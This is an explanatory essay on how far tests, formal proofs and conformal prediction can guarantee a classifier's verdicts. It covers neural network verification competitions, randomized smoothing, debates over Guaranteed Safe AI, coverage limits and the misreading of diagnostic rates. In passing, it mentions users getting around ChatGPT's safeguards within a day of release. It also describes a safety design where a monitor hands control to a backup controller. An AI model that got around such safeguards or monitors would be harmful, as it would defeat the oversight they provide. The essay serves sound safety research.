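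Suppose each photograph can be changed in 1,000 equally likely ways, and a classifier is right on the original and on all but one of the changed versions. Its worst-case error rate is 100%, because every photograph has a change that causes a mistake. Its average error rate over the changes is 0.1%. One of the measures between these two counts a photograph as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of the changes cause a mistake. With ρ = 1%, this classifier has no failures.

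A less strict standard can also make learning easier. Classes with a finite VC dimension are learnable in the ordinary sense, but Raman and colleagues cite a 2019 result that some of them cannot be learned under the worst-case standard, however much data is available, if the learner has to output a function from the class. They prove the same for the measure with a cut-off at ρ. If the penalty instead grows gradually with the share of harmful changes, a learner can succeed on every such class by minimising the average penalty on its training data.

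The reply holds when the inputs don't depend on the classifier's verdicts, but the classifier still needs to be tested on the right population. The crop-disease networks failed in the field without any adversary. An average over random changes also assumes realistic probabilities for those changes. When people can respond to the verdicts, the average may be far too optimistic. A spammer who sees which messages get through has a reason to look for the one version in a thousand that the filter gets wrong. A chemist who keeps only the highest-scoring molecules may unintentionally select ones that the program has scored too highly.

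## Can proof cover every input of a trained network?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input at once, because a verifier (a program that tries to prove properties of networks) works with whole sets of inputs instead of running the network on one at a time. A person can write such a proof by hand for a small enough network.

### A network with two inputs

Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. Take a network with two such units. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and its output is

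y = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever y is positive, and somebody wants a proof that it always answers "yes". *Interval bounds* deal with the infinitely many pairs of inputs together:

1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. ReLU replaces the negative values with 0, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 1.
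3. Subtracting at most 1 twice from 1.5 leaves at least −0.5.

This bound is correct but too loose to settle whether y can be negative. For y to reach −0.5, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. The calculation allowed this impossible case because it treated the two units separately.

Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0, and y is again at least 0.5. Every pair of inputs falls into one of the two cases, so the network always answers "yes".

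Interval bounds are *sound*, meaning that they never prove a false statement, because each step can make the range too wide but never too narrow. The drawback is that a sound verifier must sometimes return "unknown", as it would have here after step 3. One counterexample is enough to show that a property is false. For instance, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 0.5, which refutes the claim that y is always at least 0.6.

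*Branch-and-bound* automates the splitting. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound doesn't settle the question, it splits the inputs into cases and computes a bound for each. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. In exact arithmetic, this eventually settles every question for a ReLU network, but it can take a long time. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

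Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The two units together therefore output at most

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel out. This gives y ≥ 0.5 without any splitting. Carrying lines like these through a network layer by layer is called linear bound propagation. In deeper networks the lines are usually loose too, so the best verifiers combine them with branch-and-bound.

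### Proofs about the neighbourhood of one image

For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is *local robustness*. The verifier takes one photograph, lets every colour value change by up to a small amount, and tries to prove that the correct label still scores higher than every other label. If it succeeds, no adversarial example exists within that limit.

Such a proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but only a tiny fraction of all possible images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. If each value can go up or down by at most 1, the proof covers more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, so the proof covers less than one in 10⁵⁹³².

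The proof also shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable, but it is wrong about every image that doesn't show a cat. To judge whether the label is correct at the starting point, we rely on whoever labelled that photograph.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose labels the verifier proved stable. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

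| Image collection | Largest change allowed (scale 0 to 255) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Certified accuracy combines the two kinds of prediction. Each proof is a strong claim about the neighbourhood of one image, but the 66.04% is an average over test images, so it supports only a weak prediction about the next photograph. A user could run the verifier on that photograph too, but a proof would show only that the network's label for it is stable.

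Making a network provable also lowers its accuracy considerably. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* for changes of up to 8 was right on 93.6% of ordinary images, compared with 57.19% for the certified model here. Its accuracy under attack was more than twice the certified accuracy. However, only the certified figure holds against attacks that nobody has tried, provided the verifier is sound.

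### Randomized smoothing

Another method, *randomized smoothing*, doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for networks of any size. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the most common label. The noise added to each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose one label wins with probability p on noisy copies of an image. If somebody changes the image slightly, most of the noisy copies that could arise from the new image could also have arisen from the old one, so p can't fall very far. For a change of length d (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value), the probability is still at least

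Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. This stays above one half, so the label keeps its majority, as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the label is safe against every change shorter than about 1.16.

We can only estimate p from samples. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 99.993%. That limits the safe distance to about 1.9. In a photograph with 150,528 values, changing every value by 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 255 exceeds that distance.

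The guarantee covers every small change to one image, though there is a small chance that the samples were misleading. It applies to the vote, not to the original network, which may still change its label after a tiny change to the image. Like the proofs of local robustness, it does not show whether the label is right.

### How far verifiers reached in 2026

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on questions that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues describe 13 verifiers from 11 teams in the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

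The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its two developers created in two months using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple verifier, which looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 1,551.

The 93.8% is not an estimate for typical networks. Nearly a third of the questions were about sentence classifiers with around 4,000 parameters, and both leading verifiers settled all of those. But the people who proposed some of the image questions had left out any that simple methods could prove. The results for particular groups of questions are more informative.

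| Networks | Parameters | Questions α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn | 13,000 each | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 questions let only one pixel change, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. For the traffic-sign classifiers, no verifier proved any property, and all 36 answers were counterexamples.

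The properties can be very narrow. One group of questions is about whether a robot's object classifier gives the same label when the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

Some proofs cover a much larger domain. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the properties to be proved cover large parts of the range of possible situations. When researchers first studied these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. Another 12 questions concerned safety certificates for controllers, where each property had to hold for every state within stated limits. Three verifiers settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. These proofs are strong prediction in the full sense, but the systems have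 only two to six state variables, and somebody could write the property down. Image classification involves far more variables, and nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a cat.

### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Five of the 13 verifiers had no penalties, and α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of questions that its own team had designed, with counterexamples that are hard to find. Another verifier, Agate, had 955, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The published totals count invalid or missing counterexamples together with other wrong answers, so we can't tell from them how many proofs were false.

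Some false proofs may also have escaped notice. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they penalise a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. No verifier found one, so it is unclear whether all 77 extra proofs are valid. Another entrant, SobolBox, tests properties rather than proving them. It estimates the range of outputs from samples and counts a property as proved if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes those results as "high-confidence but unsound".

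In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already check proofs in mathematics. A bug in the verifier would then matter much less.

Rounding causes a different problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers store a limited number of digits. In exact arithmetic, a network that computes (x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ outputs x. With 32-bit floating-point numbers and x = 1, it outputs 0, because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. A property proved for exact arithmetic may therefore fail when a computer runs the network. Results can also vary with the order of the additions.

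Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one verifier could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the conditions by no more than 0.0001 earned full points but could not overturn another verifier's proof.

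Hatfield-Dodds (2024) goes too far in *Formal Verification is Overrated* by arguing that treating a computer's numbers as exact makes a proof's conclusions "completely irrelevant". In the two-input network, y is at least 0.5, and rounding errors are millions of times smaller. Rounding matters when the margin is tiny or the calculation is long, and some verifiers, such as PyRAT, can take it into account.

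### Limits of principle

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

If an algorithm could decide whether any given program labels the email "free prize" as spam, it could also decide whether any given program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For any program P and input w, we could write a new program that runs P on w, ignores the result and then applies the three-word spam filter to the email. The new program labels "free prize" as spam exactly when P stops on w.

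The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, argues in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their own so that a proof is possible. The theorem also doesn't apply to one run of an ordinary network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Branch-and-bound can settle any question about a ReLU network of the kind discussed here, given enough time.

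Time is therefore the real obstacle. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for all such networks would also give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A network can represent this problem as follows:

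1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b). With inputs of 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 otherwise.
3. For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive for anything in between.
4. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these results 0.

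A verifier that can determine whether such an input exists can also solve the 3-SAT problem. If it always did so in a number of steps bounded by a power of the network's size, P would equal NP. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it either way.

Complexity theorists often made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Together with the encoding above, this implied that the time to verify a network can grow exponentially with its number of inputs. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the lower bounds that assumed it. The NP-completeness result never depended on it, and an algorithm can be faster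 than every 2^(cn) and still be impractical. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 10,000.

NP-completeness is also about the worst case. VNN-COMP included 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks, and four verifiers solved them all. How hard a network is to verify can also depend on how it is written. One set of questions used a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Training can make a network easier to verify, as it did for the networks in the certified-accuracy table.

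### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers hope to go beyond proofs about networks and prove that an AI system will act safely in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

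They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but other drivers might then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They cite bridge-building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

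VNN-COMP includes a small version of this idea. In one group of 80 questions, a network controls a drone that moves in two dimensions, and the property to check is that the drone is stable. Two verifiers settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These proofs apply to the controller combined with the world model, which is itself a small network trained to approximate how such a drone moves. A real drone could still crash in a gust of wind that the model leaves out.

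Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and a physical system is never exactly the one in the proof. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Hatfield-Dodds similarly thinks a world model just moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

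*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies only on that limit will hold whatever the exact temperature is. Interval bounds use the same idea and have the same weakness, which is that a bound can be true but too loose to be useful, as "at least −0.5" was for the two-input network. Similarly, a world model that allows for everything that might happen may be too loose to prove any action safe. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and tight enough to be useful.

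The disagreement is clearest for viruses. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. The defenders suggest a cruder test, which checks whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't need a simulated body. However, Dickson points out that a DNA sequence can also do harm without a virus, for instance if someone inserts it into a cell with gene-editing tools. The protein test can't rule out harm by other routes like this, so it would be sound only for a narrower claim.

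In case the model is wrong, the defenders add a monitor that compares its predictions with what happens. If they differ, a simpler, more cautious backup controller takes over. The proof for the main controller then only has to show that, for the next few steps, the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover. This is a good answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees will last only for short periods. The guarantee was always conditional on the model, and monitoring is a way to find out when that condition fails, so it isn't pointless, as the critic who wrote "risible" says it would be if there were really a guarantee. The monitor still has to detect the failure in time for the backup to work.

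Supporters also want the world models to be learned. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build models that predict well and permit formal analysis, and it cites methods that measure how far a simplified model differs from the original. If that difference is estimated from past experience, the proof depends on a weak prediction that future experience will be similar.

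### The moonrise problem

Specifications can fail in the same way as models. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected its own signals reflected off the risen moon. Officers decided against a counter-attack, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

Wentworth argues in *The Moonrise Problem* that verifying the software would not have helped, because engineers who forgot about the moon in the program would also have forgotten it in the specification.

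Wentworth nevertheless believes that another kind of proof could work in principle. He imagines a future system that learns to predict news, radar readings and satellite images, and that generalises well to new situations. One of its internal variables would represent whether a nuclear exchange has begun. Researchers would have to prove that this variable tracks a real pattern in the data, which any better model would also have to capture. They would also have to prove that a wide range of systems, ideally including human brains, would represent that pattern separately from everything else. The engineers wouldn't need to think of the moon in advance, because the system would have learned how radar signals behave.

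This avoids writing the specification by hand, but it assumes that the system predicts well in situations unlike its training data. No training method guarantees that today. Wentworth states this assumption openly and justifies it by saying that a system that can't do this is probably not very dangerous yet. He also calls his list of properties a candidate that may be incomplete. Human concepts can also stop fitting the world. If manufacturers began to build every kind of vehicle between a car and a truck, it would be unclear which one a new vehicle is. Wentworth thinks the system could at least detect such a change and ask a person.

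Specifications are even harder to write when they concern harm to other systems. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that engineers could prove that a program does its own job and resists attacks. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server is harder, because the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world can break. Omohundro has the narrower aim of proving that infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware can withstand attacks by AI. In that case, engineers control the design of what they are protecting.

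Hatfield-Dodds doubts that large networks will ever fit into such schemes. He considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large to verify, and the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 had 138 million. One alternative is to prove something about a simpler program. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes extracting an addition algorithm from a network as Python code and proving that the code adds all numbers correctly. The proof is about the extracted program, not the network, as with the arithmetic controllers of Papazov and colleagues. Another alternative is to leave the network unverified and check each of its proposed actions.

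AI has already made some of this work easier, including writing proofs about ordinary software and, with Vibecheck, building a verifier. Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but thought modelling and specification were harder and that help with those would come too late. The CLEVER audit supports his view of which part is harder. The defenders recommend their approach for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. They don't think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to define a safe answer formally.

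## What can a person relying on a single verdict conclude?

A person who consults a classifier usually has one case in front of them, such as an email, an X-ray or a student's essay. The developers can offer only rates over many cases. A calibrated score is more specific, but it is still an average over all inputs with that score. Conformal prediction, a method from the late 1990s, attaches a guarantee to each prediction. That guarantee also holds only on average over many cases, though it can sound like a guarantee about the case at hand.

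### A set of labels that usually contains the right one

A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels instead of one label. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the method for an image classifier that gives each label a probability. Suppose its developers want the set to contain the true label 95% of the time:

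1. They collect 500 labelled images that the classifier did not see in training. These are the calibration set.
2. They give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 476th as the cut-off (476 is 95% of 501, rounded up).
4. For a new image, they compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one. The set contains every label with a score at or below the cut-off.

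If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For an image that the classifier rates 70% fox squirrel, 25% marmot and 5% bucket, the set is "fox squirrel or marmot".

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 501 scores. The score is among the lowest 476 with probability 476/501, or about 95%, and in that case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a bad one produces large sets that are of little use.

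A spam filter has only two labels, so most of its prediction sets contain just one and look like ordinary verdicts. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tried the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails, aiming for sets that include the true label 95% of the time. Averaged over eight random splits of the data, 98.6% of the sets contained exactly one label. The sets missed the true label 5.75% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

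### Right on average and always wrong for some

Statisticians call the 95% *marginal coverage*, because it is an average over all inputs. It allows 5% of inputs never to be covered.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for everyone under 25. A 24-year-old who hears "95%" would then be badly misled, although the figure is correct for all patients taken together.

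Vovk's experiment on classifying emails shows a milder version of this. With a single cut-off for both labels, the prediction sets left out the true label much more often for spam than for legitimate mail. Vovk then used a separate cut-off for each label, calibrating the one for "spam" only on spam emails and the one for "not spam" only on legitimate emails.

| Emails | Misses with one cut-off | Misses with a cut-off for each label |
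|---|---|---|
| All | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Legitimate | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |

Separate cut-offs even out the two labels, but coverage can still vary within each. What a single patient or mailbox owner would like is *conditional coverage*, which means a 95% chance of being right at each input. Write C(x) for the set that the method outputs for input x, and Y for the true label. The two guarantees are

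marginal: Pr[Y is in C(X)] ≥ 0.95, averaged over inputs X;

conditional: Pr[Y is in C(x), given that X = x] ≥ 0.95, for every x.

### Why nobody can guarantee 95% at every input

Vovk proved that no method can guarantee conditional coverage in a useful way without assumptions about the data. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) also proves this, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof. The short proof applies when no exact input ever repeats, which is a fair idealisation of photographs. It starts by supposing that a method does guarantee 95% coverage at every input, whatever the source of the data.

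1. Pick any input and any label, however absurd, such as a particular photograph of a cat and the label "truck".
2. Imagine a second source of data that is almost the same as the real one. With a tiny probability ε, it produces exactly that photograph with the label "truck". Otherwise it behaves like the real source, which never produces that exact photograph. In the second source, the photograph's label is therefore always "truck".
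3. The guarantee holds for every source. Given data from the second source, the method must include "truck" in its set for that photograph with probability at least 95%.
4. A sample of n examples from the second source contains the odd photograph with probability at most nε. For 500 examples and an ε of one in a billion, that is one in two million. The method almost always sees data that the real source could equally well have produced, so on real data it must include "truck" with probability at least 95% − nε.
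5. This is true however small ε is, so the probability is at least 95%.

The photograph and the label were arbitrary, so for any photograph the method must include each possible label at least 95% of the time. With two labels, its sets contain at least 1.9 labels on average. A method that ignores the data and outputs all the labels 95% of the time and none otherwise would do just as well. If the task is to predict a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the predicted range must be infinitely long at least 95% of the time.

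This rules out every method, including ones nobody has invented yet. It also applies when the real source is simple and well behaved, because the method's data can't show that there are no odd exceptions. Much the same argument works for 100-bit inputs if all 2¹⁰⁰ strings are equally likely, since changing the label of one string almost never affects a sample of 500. The argument doesn't apply to the three-word spam filter, because there are only eight possible emails and its owner can calibrate each one separately if each is common enough.

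The exceptions in the proof resemble the deceivers of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, which agree with the target everywhere except in one small part of the input space. Someone who knows that similar inputs have similar labels can rule out such exceptions. Lei and Wasserman's method approaches conditional coverage as the data grow, if the probabilities vary smoothly enough with the input. A finite sample cannot confirm this assumption.

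Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. One way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses (0.5% of patients) fell within a single group of 10%, they would be only 5% of that group. But this makes the ranges much wider for everyone, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

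### How low can coverage be?

Average coverage does place some limit on how many inputs can have poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that if the average is at least 1 − α, then for any fraction δ,

coverage is at least 1 − α/δ on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs.

With 95% average coverage, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. If more than 10% of inputs had coverage below 50%, they alone would produce misses in more than 5% of all cases. The bound depends only on the average, so it applies to any conformal predictor.

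An average accuracy of 95% offers an individual patient little assurance. It guarantees only that the classifier is right at least half the time on at least 90% of inputs. The classifier could still be wrong every time on 5% of inputs, because all its misses could fall there. To ensure that it is right at least 90% of the time on at least 90% of inputs, developers would have to aim for an average of 99%.

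Colombo also gives a tighter bound for predictors whose coverage varies little from input to input. On CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures, he estimated the variance of the coverage at about 0.007. If that estimate is accurate, at least 90% of the pictures have coverage of about 70% or more. But he got the estimate by averaging over similar pictures, which can hide isolated failures.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

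Developers can give a useful guarantee for groups they name beforehand. If they calibrate separately on patients under 25, the 95% guarantee holds for that group. Each group needs enough calibration cases, because with fewer than 19 the method must include every label to reach 95%. Vovk suggests avoiding groups with fewer than about 100.

Separate calibration requires groups that don't overlap, but people belong to many groups at once. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) removes this restriction. Its method can guarantee exactly 95% coverage for every group on a list, such as women, smokers and people over 60, by adjusting the cut-off according to which of the groups a person belongs to. The method also protects against some changes of population, if the developers list the possible changes in advance and the relation between inputs and labels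 stays the same.

This seems to be the best guarantee an individual can get without further assumptions, but it depends on which groups someone chose to list. Coverage of 95% for women and 95% for people over 60 does not ensure 95% for women over 60. Developers could add that group, and then women over 60 who smoke, but each narrower group has fewer calibration cases.

They can also search for groups they forgot. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) train a second classifier to predict which cases' prediction sets will miss the true label. If it does better on fresh cases than a constant forecast of 95% coverage, coverage must be uneven. If it doesn't, coverage may still be uneven, because the second classifier may have failed to find the pattern.

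### Calibrating only once

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues object in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) that a hospital typically calibrates a system once and then uses it on many patients. If the calibration set is unrepresentative, all of those patients get less than 95% coverage.

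They tested this with a classifier that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types, using a coverage target of 90%. When they calibrated on only ten images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% expected in theory. With ten images, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores, so coverage is below 85% only if all ten fall among the lowest 85% of all scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 images, no calibration gave coverage below 85%.

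The objection is correct, and it matters for rare diseases, where a hospital may have only a few dozen labelled cases. Elsewhere, more data solves the problem. According to a formula of Vovk's, we can be 95% confident that a system calibrated once on 500 cases with a target of 95% has coverage of at least about 93%. But no amount of data can ensure that coverage holds at every input.

### What doctors take a positive test to mean

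Even a correct rate can mislead people who misread it. Most research on such misreading concerns medical tests. People who use these tests, like people who use a classifier, have to combine a verdict with its error rates and the base rate.

*Explaining computation of predictive values* describes an early study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 70–80%. The correct answer was 7.8%. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* reports that 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a similar task in a later study. People often mistake the detection rate for the share of positive results that are correct.

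For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 723 practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test in four scenarios from ordinary practice, and 585 responded. The Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* reports some typical answers. For a healthy 45-year-old woman with a positive mammogram, practitioners estimated a 50% probability of breast cancer, but the evidence supports less than 10%. For a 35-year-old smoker with a positive chest X-ray, they estimated a 95% probability of pneumonia, but the evidence supports at most 65%.

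Besides misreading the test, the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study overestimated the probability of disease in all four scenarios before any test result came in. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found similar overestimates among 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before testing was 10%, while the evidence in that scenario pointed to 0.2%.

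Starting from the wrong base rate can do as much harm as misunderstanding the test. Suppose a mammogram detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women, so that a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by ten. A doctor who wrongly assumes a base rate of 10% and applies Bayes' rule correctly will conclude that a woman who tests positive has a 53% chance of cancer. With the correct base rate of 0.2%, the same calculation gives 2%. Better training in probability would not correct the doctor's answer, but printing the base rate next to the result might.

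### Which ways of reporting help

In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people reason better about tests when the numbers are given as *natural frequencies*, or counts of people, instead of percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* uses the mammogram just described, with a base rate of 1%. Of 1,000 women, 9 with breast cancer and about 89 without it test positive, so about 9% of the positive results are correct. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader has fewer numbers to combine.

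*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomised trial in which 329 medical and psychology students each worked with both natural frequencies and odds with likelihood ratios. When asked for the probability of disease after one positive test, 36.2% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. The 162 psychology students showed no clear difference between the two formats. Likelihood ratios shorten the calculation for someone who knows the method, but they are evidently a poor way to present a verdict to someone who doesn't. Even with natural frequencies, nearly two thirds of the answers were wrong, so it seems safer to print the final probability as well.

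*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* links clinical experience and a habit of questioning one's first answer to fewer mistakes in interpreting diagnostic tests.

People can also sensibly discount an AI system's answers when those answers express uncertainty. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers.

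Without such signals, people tend to trust AI too much. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models' answers were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. This rewording helps only if the model's internal confidence is informative about whether its answers are right.

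Sets of labels can help too. In a randomised trial published by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues in 2024, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. A conformal set is small for easy cases and large for hard ones, so the user can judge from its size when to look more carefully.

### Detectors of AI writing

Teachers who use software to detect AI-written essays rely on single verdicts, and a false alarm can do serious harm. OpenAI released such a detector in January 2023. By the company's figures, it flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones, so a flag multiplied the odds that a text was AI-written by only about 2.9. If one essay in ten was AI-written, a flagged essay still had a 76% chance of being written by a human. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

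Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, claimed a false-alarm rate below 1% for its own detector. Vanderbilt University calculated that even a rate of 1% would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin in 2022. Vanderbilt switched the detector off in August 2023, and also objected that Turnitin had not explained in detail how the detector reached its verdicts.

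A detector's false-alarm rate can also be far higher for some groups than it is overall. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors (Turnitin's was not among them) on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, although they rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. A flag from one of these detectors was therefore almost no evidence that a student writing in a second language had used AI.

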